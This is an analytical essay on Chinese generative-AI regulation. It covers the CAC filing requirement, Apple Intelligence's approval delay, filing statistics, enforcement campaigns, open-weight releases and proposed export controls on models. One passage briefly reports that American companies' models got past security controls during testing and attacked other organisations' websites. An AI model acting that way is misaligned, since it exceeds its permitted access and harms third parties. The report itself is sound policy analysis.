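Angela Zhang argues that changes like these matter mainly as signals. Chinese officials have wide discretion, and their careers depend on their superiors. When several ministries negotiate over a draft and produce a softer version, officials and investors conclude that the supporters of growth have won, and officials enforce the text leniently. She describes the same sequence in China's e-commerce law, whose first draft had eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after technology companies lobbied. A rule can therefore look strict but bind firms very little, and foreigners who read only the text will overestimate its effect.

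Angela Zhang also argues that the approval requirement had barely slowed the large companies. The CAC cleared 11 companies about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. By January 2024, according to Baidu's founder, Robin Li, Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, and only about 40 had approval. Zhang cites these figures as a sign of how much AI activity goes unregulated. Someone who thinks the regime proves that states can bind AI firms could just as easily conclude that the other models were waiting for approval, since it is unclear from the figures alone how many of their developers wanted to serve the public.

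Others have since repeated this position. In *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Star, Graham Webster of Stanford says that Chinese officials have to weigh whether enforcement "could undermine entrepreneurship and business vitality". Angela Zhang returned to the subject in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on China's new five-year plan. The plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which the state lets a technology spread and steps in once concrete problems appear. She writes that Beijing took this permissive approach with the early internet and now takes it with generative AI.

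Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing punished its largest technology companies so severely that they lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, which a state that always yields to growth would not have done. Angela Zhang explains this as part of a cycle in which regulation moves from lax to harsh and back to lax, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. Singer and Sheehan describe a similar cycle, driven by the economy and by how far ahead China's leaders think its technology is. It is therefore more accurate to say that the Chinese state can impose enormous losses on companies when its leaders want something more than growth, and that in AI the only such thing so far has been control of speech.

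Such an arrangement would weaken rules on catastrophic risk. Angela Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once a danger is "clear and present", because failure would damage the Party's legitimacy. But she worries that AI disasters may give no clear warning, and that by the time senior leaders are convinced, it could be too late to reverse the harm. Chinese scholars sometimes present this reactive approach as a strength. *Progressive AI regulation*, a 2026 opinion article by Linghan Zhang in the state-run China Daily, praises "rapid, targeted regulatory responses to concrete problems". When she welcomed the Interim Measures in July 2023, she said that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity of all, using *anquan* (safety or security) as a reason to regulate less.

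### Two meanings of "safety"

Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, argued in July 2025 that Western experts saw an agreement with China that does not exist. He named Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He also named Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who had argued that official Chinese uses of "AI safety" were beginning to include international concerns. The third was Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer, who had found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and foreign developers and cited the commitments of December 2024 as evidence.

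In reply, Colville points out that ten of the seventeen companies that signed those commitments also contributed to the 2025 standard for generative AI, as did two scientists who had written about AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew its contents when they signed. When they promised to test their models for "safety and security", they probably meant the tests they were helping to write, which put political security first.

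Colville then looks at what those tests reward. A body with a key role in drafting the standard helped produce sample questions marketed as a supplement to it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

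Putting a few questions to three chatbots shows only that the content rules shape their answers, which nobody in this debate denies. The point about authorship is stronger but still circumstantial, since a company can train its model to avoid the subject of Taiwan and also worry about biological weapons. The people he criticises do not overlook censorship either. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), called information control a central goal of all three Chinese rules on algorithms and AI, while noting that they contained much else. The remaining disagreement is over whether official Chinese thinking about *anquan* has since widened to include catastrophe, and whether companies would act on that wider view.

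A technical argument on the same side is that content tests don't measure dangerous capabilities. A company can pass a content test by teaching its model to decline the forbidden questions, but that model may still be very good at breaking into computer networks. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do, often by giving it tools and many attempts. An inspector who has spent three years on content tests has learned how to handle companies and paperwork, but perhaps little about evaluating capabilities.

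Colville also objects on moral grounds. One recognised catastrophic risk from AI is that it could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. If the filing system leads firms to train every public chatbot in China to do some of this, its success is partly a harm, and anyone who presents it as a model of AI safety has to address that harm.

### A party-state is a special case

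The remaining argument is that China has bound its AI companies, but that this doesn't mean much for other governments. It has no obvious proponent. The best material to support it is in Angela Zhang's work, although she uses that material for a different purpose.

Officials at every level of the Chinese state answer upwards, so a signal from the top can move the whole bureaucracy. The courts are not independent, and judges are expected to follow central policy. Chinese lawyers have a saying that the law decides small cases and politics decides big ones. A company that thought the CAC had treated it unfairly would have little hope of winning in court. It would also be challenging a government that may be its investor and customer.

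Foreign competition also matters. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. A Chinese company that waits months for a filing number loses time, but its domestic rivals have to wait too, and it has much less to fear from American ones. A European government would face a harder choice about making its own developers wait, because its citizens could use American chatbots in the meantime.

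Angela Zhang says in DigiChina's *Forum* that once China decides an industry is strategic, its hierarchy can align laws, approvals and local trials faster than a democracy can. Her example is driverless taxis, which operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but have permission for commercial service in only six American ones. She adds that slower, more decentralised government can better protect liberty and public safety. Her example of a state speeding up a technology does not by itself show that only such a state could slow one down.

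Several writers think other countries can still learn from China's rules. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* describes them as an attempt at authoritarian social control that also gives people meaningful protections, and urges the United States to write its own AI laws. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI* recommends that Western regulators study China's experience, and quotes Sheehan's view that they "can actually learn a lot" from it. These arguments concern the design of rules, and a legislature can copy a registry or a duty to label deepfakes but still lack the power that makes Chinese companies comply.

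### Which of these can be true together

Much of the four arguments is compatible. James Zhang's group writes about authority and Angela Zhang about willingness, and a state may have much of one and little of the other. Angela Zhang agrees with Colville about the tests, criticizing the security assessments for focusing on information control and neglecting other parts of AI safety. James Zhang's group would also accept Colville's description of the current tests but, unlike him, they think officials could add other tests to the same procedure.

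The party-state argument is harder to reconcile with Angela Zhang's. It depends on the Chinese state being unusually strong, but she describes a state that softened its rules within three months, after companies and ministries objected. If concern for growth can weaken regulation in China as it does in democracies, then democracies may be able to learn more from China's case than the party-state argument allows.

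*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, sets side by side two statements that appear to contradict each other. Sheehan writes that officials turned registration into something more like licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. Angela Zhang, drawing on interviews with lawyers and scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, writes that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before they launch. Her interviewees may have been describing registration, the lighter route, in which case both statements could be true of different products. If they meant the large models themselves, one of the two scholars is wrong, and whether the regime is an existence proof that states can bind AI firms depends on which one.

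### The questions of fact

Much of the rest of the disagreement is about facts, and it comes down to six questions.

1. **Does the filing requirement keep products off the market?** The existence proof needs cases in which a company that wanted to launch could not. If everyone passes after some paperwork, the regime shows only that companies will fill in forms.
2. **What does the filing leave out?** A model can do damage inside the company that made it, in the hands of people who download it, or abroad. The more of these cases escape the rule, the less a catastrophic-risk test at the point of filing would achieve. The commerce ministry's proposed export licence bears on this directly.
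3. **Does Beijing enforce the rules when they slow its own companies?** Angela Zhang's argument predicts that it will retreat, except where political speech is involved. A costly rule that officials kept in force for some other reason would count against her.
4. **Could tests written for content detect catastrophic risk?** James Zhang's group need the procedure to carry over even if the questions do not. Colville's readers will doubt that a regulator with a propaganda background has the skills or the interest.
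5. **Are Chinese regulators moving towards catastrophic risk?** Guidance and speeches are weak evidence here, because a ministry can publish them without making any company do anything. A binding duty with a test attached would be much stronger.
6. **Could other states do the same?** That depends on which features of the Chinese system do the work. A power to keep an app out of the app stores is something a parliament could create by statute, whereas obedient courts are something most democracies would refuse to have.

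## Whether the filing requirement keeps products off the market

The filing requirement holds a product back only if the company has it ready, wants to launch it and has to wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Baidu was probably in that position for part of 2023, and Apple was in it for at least several months of 2026.

### The first approvals, August 2023

Baidu, China's leading search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but limited access to invited users for the next five and a half months. Late on 30 August, the authorities disclosed the first approvals. At about 11 p.m., Baidu announced the end of the waiting list and made the app available for download, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023). SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, soon opened its own chatbot to the public. Companies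 rarely launch an important product an hour before midnight, so Baidu very likely had the public version ready and released it as soon as it could.

KrASIA lists eight approved organisations, five in Beijing and three in Shanghai. Angela Zhang's count of 11 probably includes approvals that became public later. The eight had spent very different lengths of time in limited testing. ByteDance's Douyin Group had begun outside tests of its chatbot, Doubao, only on 17 August. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had approval for a service it had not yet introduced, according to *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. Some of the eight had also released open-weight models, which needed no filing, earlier that summer.

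Regulation doesn't explain all of the five and a half months between Ernie Bot's debut and its public launch. The CAC published its draft rules almost four weeks after the debut, and the Interim Measures took effect only on 15 August. A company with a new and error-prone chatbot also has its own good reasons to start with a small group of users. But on 20 June the CAC included Ernie Bot in its published list of deep synthesis algorithms, and Baidu still kept the waiting list for another ten weeks. An entry in the algorithm registry was evidently not enough for a public launch, even before the Interim Measures were in force.

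Four companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August, all after obtaining approval, Daily Sabah reported. Investors treated the approvals as news. Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong and SenseTime's by as much as 7.3%, and an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies called Baidu's approval "a positive surprise". Prices would probably have moved less if everyone had expected the CAC to approve the products as a formality on a known date.

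The 2023 approvals therefore support the modest claim that large Chinese companies did not open their chatbots to everyone until the CAC agreed, and that at least one was ready before then. The CAC also acted quickly once the rules were in force.

### Apple's wait

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features in Apple's phones, tablets and computers, including tools that rewrite text, summarise notifications, translate speech and edit photos. Apple announced them in June 2024, launched them in the United States that October and brought them to the European Union in April 2025. On 1 December 2026 the general public in mainland China still did not have them.

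In November 2024, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign phone makers would find the process "simple and straightforward" if they used a Chinese firm's already approved model, but "difficult and long" if they brought their own, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*. Samsung had already taken the easier route, using Baidu's Ernie model for some features of the Galaxy phones it began selling in China in January 2024. Apple was talking to Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot. China brought in 17% of Apple's revenue, and the company's sales there had fallen by 8% over the preceding year.

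In February 2025 Apple chose Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the deal. According to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, Apple's own models would still run on the device, Alibaba would add a layer to censor their output, and Baidu would manage search and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera shows. The arrangement would apply only to devices bought in China.

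In August 2026 Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, according to PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market*. A company that trains its own model needs a full filing, so Apple seems to have chosen at least part of the route that the CAC official had called difficult and long, rather than simply swapping its models for approved ones.

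Apple's target date for launching Apple Intelligence in China kept slipping. The company first aimed for the middle of 2025, then for one of two software updates around the end of that year, and then for an update in the first half of 2026. MacMagazine's *Apple Intelligence poderá só chegar à China com o iOS 26.4* (2025) takes these dates from Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman. In Shanghai in October 2025, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said the company was working on the launch but gave no date.

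In the early hours of 31 March 2026, the features appeared on some iPhones in mainland China. Apple soon withdrew the update, but users who had already downloaded the features reported that they could translate, edit photos, get help with writing and make personalised emoji. City News Service, a Shanghai news site, reported that Apple called the release a software glitch and said a real launch depended on regulatory approval. Gurman also thought it was an accident, partly because the features relied on Google's reverse image search, and China blocks Google.

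The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* quotes You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, who warned that even a brief, unintended release could count as offering an unapproved service and expose Apple to penalties. Press reports of Apple's later clearance mention no penalty, so if the CAC punished Apple, it did so quietly. The episode is still useful evidence that the filing requirement keeps products off the market, since Apple was technically able to switch on a version of the service in China overnight but switched it off again because it did not have permission.

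On 15 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that it had cleared seven generative AI services that run on phones (*关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). Apple's Shanghai subsidiary had completed its filing on 8 July, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. The other six services came from Huawei, Vivo, Xiaomi, Nubia, Oppo and Samsung, according to 聯合新聞網's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜*. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the CAC had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

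MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* predicted an autumn launch, since companies usually launch within a few months of approval. But Apple needed more clearances. By mid-October the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had granted network access permits that let Apple add Alibaba's models to iPhones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple released a test version to developers in China on 4 November and promised a public release in December. On 1 December it sent developers a third test version, and 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) still predicted a public release that month.

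The announced features apply only to iPhones, but Apple will support its other devices once it has the necessary approvals, according to IT之家's *iOS 27.3 首个开发者预览版推送，国行 iPhone 苹果 Apple 智能将至*. ChinaTechNews adds that the Chinese version will lack the new AI version of Siri and the image generator Image Playground, and will offer only limited text generation. Apple may have left some of these out for its own reasons, but the approval process probably changed what Chinese customers will get as well as when. Some users of the test version found that Siri answered questions with Baidu search results, according to Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market*.

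### What else could explain the delay

MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) attributes the delay to both finding a partner and winning approval, so the whole period from October 2024 to December 2026 should not be counted as time the CAC spent reviewing Apple's paperwork.

Apple spent the first few months choosing a partner. It then had to build and test a different product, with a Chinese model, a Chinese filter and a replacement for Google's image search. According to TechNode, test software from the summer of 2026 contained references to a security mechanism from an unnamed local company, which the phone would download and update automatically while it processed requests on the device. This closely resembles the filter that the 2025 standard requires on devices. Chinese rules caused the delay because they made this work necessary, but a company that had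 started earlier or accepted a ready-made model would have lost less time.

The CAC may not have been ready either. It had no record of clearing phone-specific models before July 2026, and the national standard's section covering on-device services took effect only in November 2025. It cleared Apple together with five Chinese phone makers. Three more phone services, from Honor, Xiaomi and the start-up StepFun, followed in September (etnet, *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機*, 2026). This pattern suggests that the CAC opened a new category once it had worked out how to review it. Chinese phone makers suffered less from the wait than Apple because their phones already had other AI features, and some officials may not have minded that.

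In mid-2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was delaying the application from Apple and Alibaba as relations with Washington worsened. American officials also objected to the partnership, which they feared would help a Chinese AI company. If the CAC was using Apple as leverage in the trade war, the case still shows that it could keep a product off the market, but it is much weaker evidence about how long an ordinary applicant waits or whether safety had anything to do with the delay.

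The strongest evidence that regulation alone delayed a product covers a shorter period. Gurman reported that by the spring of 2026 Apple Intelligence for China had been technically ready for months and lacked only approval. The version that got out in March casts doubt on this, because it used Google and a finished Chinese product would not have. Apple may have released the wrong version, or the Chinese one may have needed more work than Gurman's sources thought. If Gurman was right, the CAC held back a finished product for at least several months before July. The further clearances account for some of the time after that.

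Apple is about as hard a test as the regime could face. It had the money to fight, a large business in China and a product already on sale in most of the world, but it still waited. The wait hurt its business less than many analysts expected. Huawei narrowly overtook it in Chinese phone shipments in 2025, but Apple's shipments rose by 24.4% in the second quarter of 2026, before it had any AI features there. The same delay would have done far more harm to a company whose only product was a chatbot.

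### 1,245 filings and an unknown number of failures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes a running total of the services that have completed a filing. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the early figures. The figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) has the total for 1 November 2025, and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color has the one for August 2026. The last row comes from the CAC.

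| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | – |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster, with local offices recording 224 in September and October 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2024.

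The series shows the regulator clearing 50 services a month, so the filing requirement is not stifling the industry. According to official figures cited by ABC Color, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that filing keeps most chatbots from the Chinese public.

The CAC's notice cannot show how many products the requirement stopped, because the CAC does not publish the number of applications, refusals or withdrawals, or how long each applicant waited. If 140 companies had been seeking a filing in September and October 2026, the 133 that succeeded would be 95% of the total and filing would look like a formality, but if 700 had been, the same 133 would be 19% and filing would look like a severe barrier.

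Even if the CAC published a count of formal refusals, that count would not show how many products the requirement keeps off the market. Officials who dislike an application can keep asking for changes until the company satisfies them or gives up, and a company that gives up has never received a refusal. Kapok, the hypothetical Guangzhou company, would appear on the public list the day it passed, but not if it ran out of money in its third round of testing. The list also omits any founder who looked at the requirements and decided to sell software to factories instead.

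The rising totals are also hard to interpret as a trend. They could have risen because the CAC became more lenient, hired more reviewers or cleared a backlog, or because more companies applied. The CAC also evidently does not subtract a service when it closes, since the 64 services of 2023, the 238 added in 2024 and the 446 added in 2025 come to exactly 748. The number of filed services still running is therefore probably lower than 1,245, perhaps much lower. As ABC Color points out, the figures do not equal the number of models or companies either, since one company may file several services.

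Outsiders know about failed applications only from isolated cases, such as the Hangzhou company that failed its first audit, which shows that officials do fail applicants. A dated list of applications would show more clearly whether the requirement keeps products off the market than further growth in the filing total would. Until the CAC publishes such a list, individual cases such as Apple's are better evidence than the filing totals.

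### Enforcement against services that did not wait

A filing requirement keeps products off the market only if companies cannot safely ignore it. The authorities began acting against services that lacked permission before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis by Xie and Zhao, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences required in China and cited the deep synthesis rules. Press reports at the time identified the operator as Apple, which was itself subject to the same system a year later.

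The removals show that the CAC can sometimes keep products off the market with little work. One company with a great deal to lose in China removed the products after reading the rules or a message from officials, so officials did not have to trace nearly 100 developers, some of them perhaps abroad.

Local offices handle many of the smaller cases. In 2024 a district cyberspace office in Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, summoned a company that had launched a website built on ChatGPT without an assessment or a filing, and ordered it to stop. Such a summons (*yuetan*, 约谈) is a formal meeting at which officials tell a company what it has done wrong. Another district office in the city gave the operator of an AI writing site a warning and suspended its writing function for 15 days after the site produced prohibited content. These penalties are mild, and a small operator could survive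 either, but only by changing its service.

The largest known effort is a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI, which began in April 2025. Its targets included services that had skipped filing or registration, tools that undress people in photographs, and unlabelled fakes. In June the CAC reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products (apps, mini-programs and agents) and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Shanghai's office reported that 15 large platforms in the city had removed about 820,000 items, acted against about 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 agents, which on these platforms are mostly customised chatbots.

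Chinese agencies tend to report campaign results in large round numbers that outsiders cannot check. The totals also count companies that launched a model without a filing together with filed services that broke the content rules, and most of Shanghai's figures concern ordinary content moderation by platforms. But if even a fraction of the 3,500 products were unfiled, the campaign shows both that officials look for offenders and that many products had reached the public without permission. The 3,500 figure is more than ten times the number of services that had completed a filing by the end of 2024, which was 302.

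The developers of Alien Chat, an app that let users talk to AI companions, received the harshest known punishment. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted two of them of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. They appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. The prosecution frightened other makers of companion apps because it held developers responsible for users' private sexual conversations with a model.

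The case is weak evidence about the filing requirement, however. The crime was obscenity, an offence much older than any Chinese rule on AI, and the prosecutors did not need the Interim Measures to bring the charge. The case shows that a developer in China can go to prison for what a chatbot writes, but not that anyone goes to prison for launching one before completing the filing.

### Fines or exclusion

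The fines for failing to file, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), are too small to explain why large companies wait. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules contained fines of the same size, but the final text dropped them. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, officials apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials may warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they may suspend the service.

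In the spring of 2023, Baidu could easily have paid the maximum fine, but it could not have built a business on a chatbot that the CAC might shut down the following week. An unfiled product is also close to worthless for any other company that needs app stores to reach its users or investors to fund its computing, whatever the fine.

Apple's position was slightly different. The duty on app stores to check for a filing would not have stopped it, because it runs its own app store and installs its AI features with the phone's software. But it needs the industry ministry's permits for its phones, and it has shops, suppliers and a sixth of its revenue in China. It had also seen the CAC take DiDi's apps off the market in 2021. Even without an explicit threat, Apple could work out that an unapproved launch would put much more at risk than its AI features.

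This pressure is weaker on small operators. Someone who runs a small website on a foreign model has no permits to lose and can reopen under another name, and the 2025 campaign suggests that many people launch without filing. The authorities have to find these sites, summon their operators and block access after the launch, when some of the harm may already have happened. This weakness may matter less for catastrophic risk than for content control, because the companies able to train the most capable models are mostly large, visible and dependent on official goodwill.

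## What the filing does not cover, and the proposed licence for sending models abroad

The Interim Measures require a filing only when a generative AI service opens to the public in mainland China. By then the developer may have been running the model internally for months, and may already have published it for anyone in the world to download.

### The rule at each stage of a model's life

Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which contains the exemption for research and internal use, settles most cases.

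| Stage | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Deciding article |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Not by itself. If the developer later offers the model to the public, it has to answer for the training data | Article 2 for the exemption, Article 7 for the data |
| Use inside the company | No | Article 2 |
| Business customers | Yes, if the public can reach the model through the supplier's interface or the customer's app. Probably not, if only the customer's staff use it | Articles 2 and 22 |
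| Public service at home | Yes, and the service needs a filing | Articles 2 and 17 |
| Published weights | No article mentions them, and in practice publishing them has needed no filing | Article 2, by omission |
| Service abroad | No, if all the users are outside mainland China | Article 2 |

The rules are least clear for business customers. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it only supplies a programming interface, but the Measures never define "the public". If Kapok, the hypothetical company in Guangzhou, installs its model on a hospital's own computers for doctors to use, neither Kapok nor the hospital has offered anything to the public. If the hospital then puts the model into an app for patients, someone has to file or register.

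Kapok could also sell access to customers in Singapore without showing the model to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Article 20 covers only services provided from abroad into China.

These exemptions make sense in a system built for content control, because text that only a company's engineers read can't sway public opinion, and neither can a chatbot that nobody in China uses. They make much less sense for catastrophic risk, because a model can do harm even if the public never uses it.

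### Harm before release and after publication

In the summer of 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, 2026). The incidents led to calls for more secure testing environments. A Chinese developer whose model did the same during a test might well break the country's cybersecurity laws. But the developer would not have had to file before running the test, so the CAC would have had no occasion to review the model beforehand.

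Open-weight models are harder to control after release. Anyone who downloads the weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model responds, can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and train it further. Nobody can recall the weights after that, and *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) points out that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Officials can order Kapok to switch off its public chatbot if it turns out to be dangerous, but they cannot switch off a copy of a model on a stranger's server.

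Attackers already use such models. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A few months earlier, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

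A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, the one actor with enough, already has stronger models. His argument is reasonable when applied to a rival government breaking into the Chinese state's networks, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who can do a lot of damage without operating at that scale.

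### R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, in January 2025. It needed the CAC's acceptance to serve the Chinese public, but it did not need a filing to let the rest of the world download the model. R1's success also changed other companies' plans. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that Z.ai had learned from R1 that it could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from related services. He added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there don't trust a service run from China.

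Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. In blind tests by developers, the model ranked first on a leaderboard for coding the visible parts of websites. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to publish the weights of such a capable model.

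Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government certainly has the means to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials evidently did not see the open distribution of Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This is probably right, but it assumes that someone in government had assessed the model, and the Interim Measures did not assign anyone to do so.

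Z.ai itself decided to delay the release of GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find and exploit flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. During the delay, only selected security partners had access. Z.ai also said that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in Linux and other widely used software. It warned affected organisations before it published the weights later that month.

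Neither Axios nor Ding and Anderson mention any Chinese official in connection with the delay, though one may have been involved. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that, by early July, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Z.ai therefore knew that the government was worried about models like GLM-5.3 when it chose to wait, and it may have hoped to show that no rule was necessary. On the public evidence, the delay was voluntary, but Z.ai had reason to think officials were watching.

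The two weeks gave defenders some time to repair their software. But Z.ai acknowledged that once it released the weights, it could not control how people modified or used the model. No rule required Z.ai, or the next company, to wait.

### Why Beijing has left weights alone

The Chinese government has good reasons for tolerating open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing models makes up for some of this shortage by letting developers worldwide improve them. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to open models. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run the models offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that might cut them off. Developing countries that build on Chinese models may also come to accept Chinese technical standards.

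Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this tolerance. The Chinese internet is so heavily monitored that a private copy of a model would not help anyone reach large numbers of people unnoticed, and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own systems, or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen, is more likely to change officials' minds. Officials may also believe it is safe to wait. If the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, as people in Silicon Valley generally believe, the Americans will probably run into new dangers first. But a warning from America would come too late for any weights Chinese companies had already published.

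Chinese scholars have proposed a more systematic approach. In May 2026, at a discussion convened by the intellectual property court of China's supreme court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested dividing open-source AI into tiers. Developers of basic technology would only have to file. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers would keep technology vital to national security closed, or open it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

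By then the commerce ministry was well into its own draft, which it had begun in the first half of the year, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), which summarises a Yuyuan Tantian post. The article also cites two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, who said that officials had adjusted the technical criteria over several months and accepted a number of companies' suggestions. At the meetings in or before July, officials had also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That suggests they were at least as concerned about losing valuable technology as about accidents.

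### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The catalogue is much older than the filing regime, and the commerce ministry has revised it regularly since 2001. It is based on foreign trade law, not on the CAC's powers over content.

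Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, counts six of the AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. Akin, another law firm, sets out the entries in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They fall into these groups.

| Field | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and offered as services | Models trained on "important data"; the core technology of models that pass any one of three thresholds |
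| Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Agents above set levels of skill in planning, cooperation, tool use and strategic decisions |
| Cyber | Technology that generates malicious code, disguises it and could attack the same sensitive systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks |
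| Detection and language | Highly accurate detection of fakes in data that crosses China's borders | Other highly accurate detection of fakes; hiding information in images and video; voice recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
| Hardware | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and "important data" is the class below it. A company could train a model on such data in China, keep the data there and still need permission to send the weights abroad. Important data are exempt if they make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets certain other conditions, or if they are lawfully public.

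The three thresholds for large models matter most to the leading developers. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten when the company exports it. The controls would cover the model's weights, source code and design, and the methods used to train it and run it faster.

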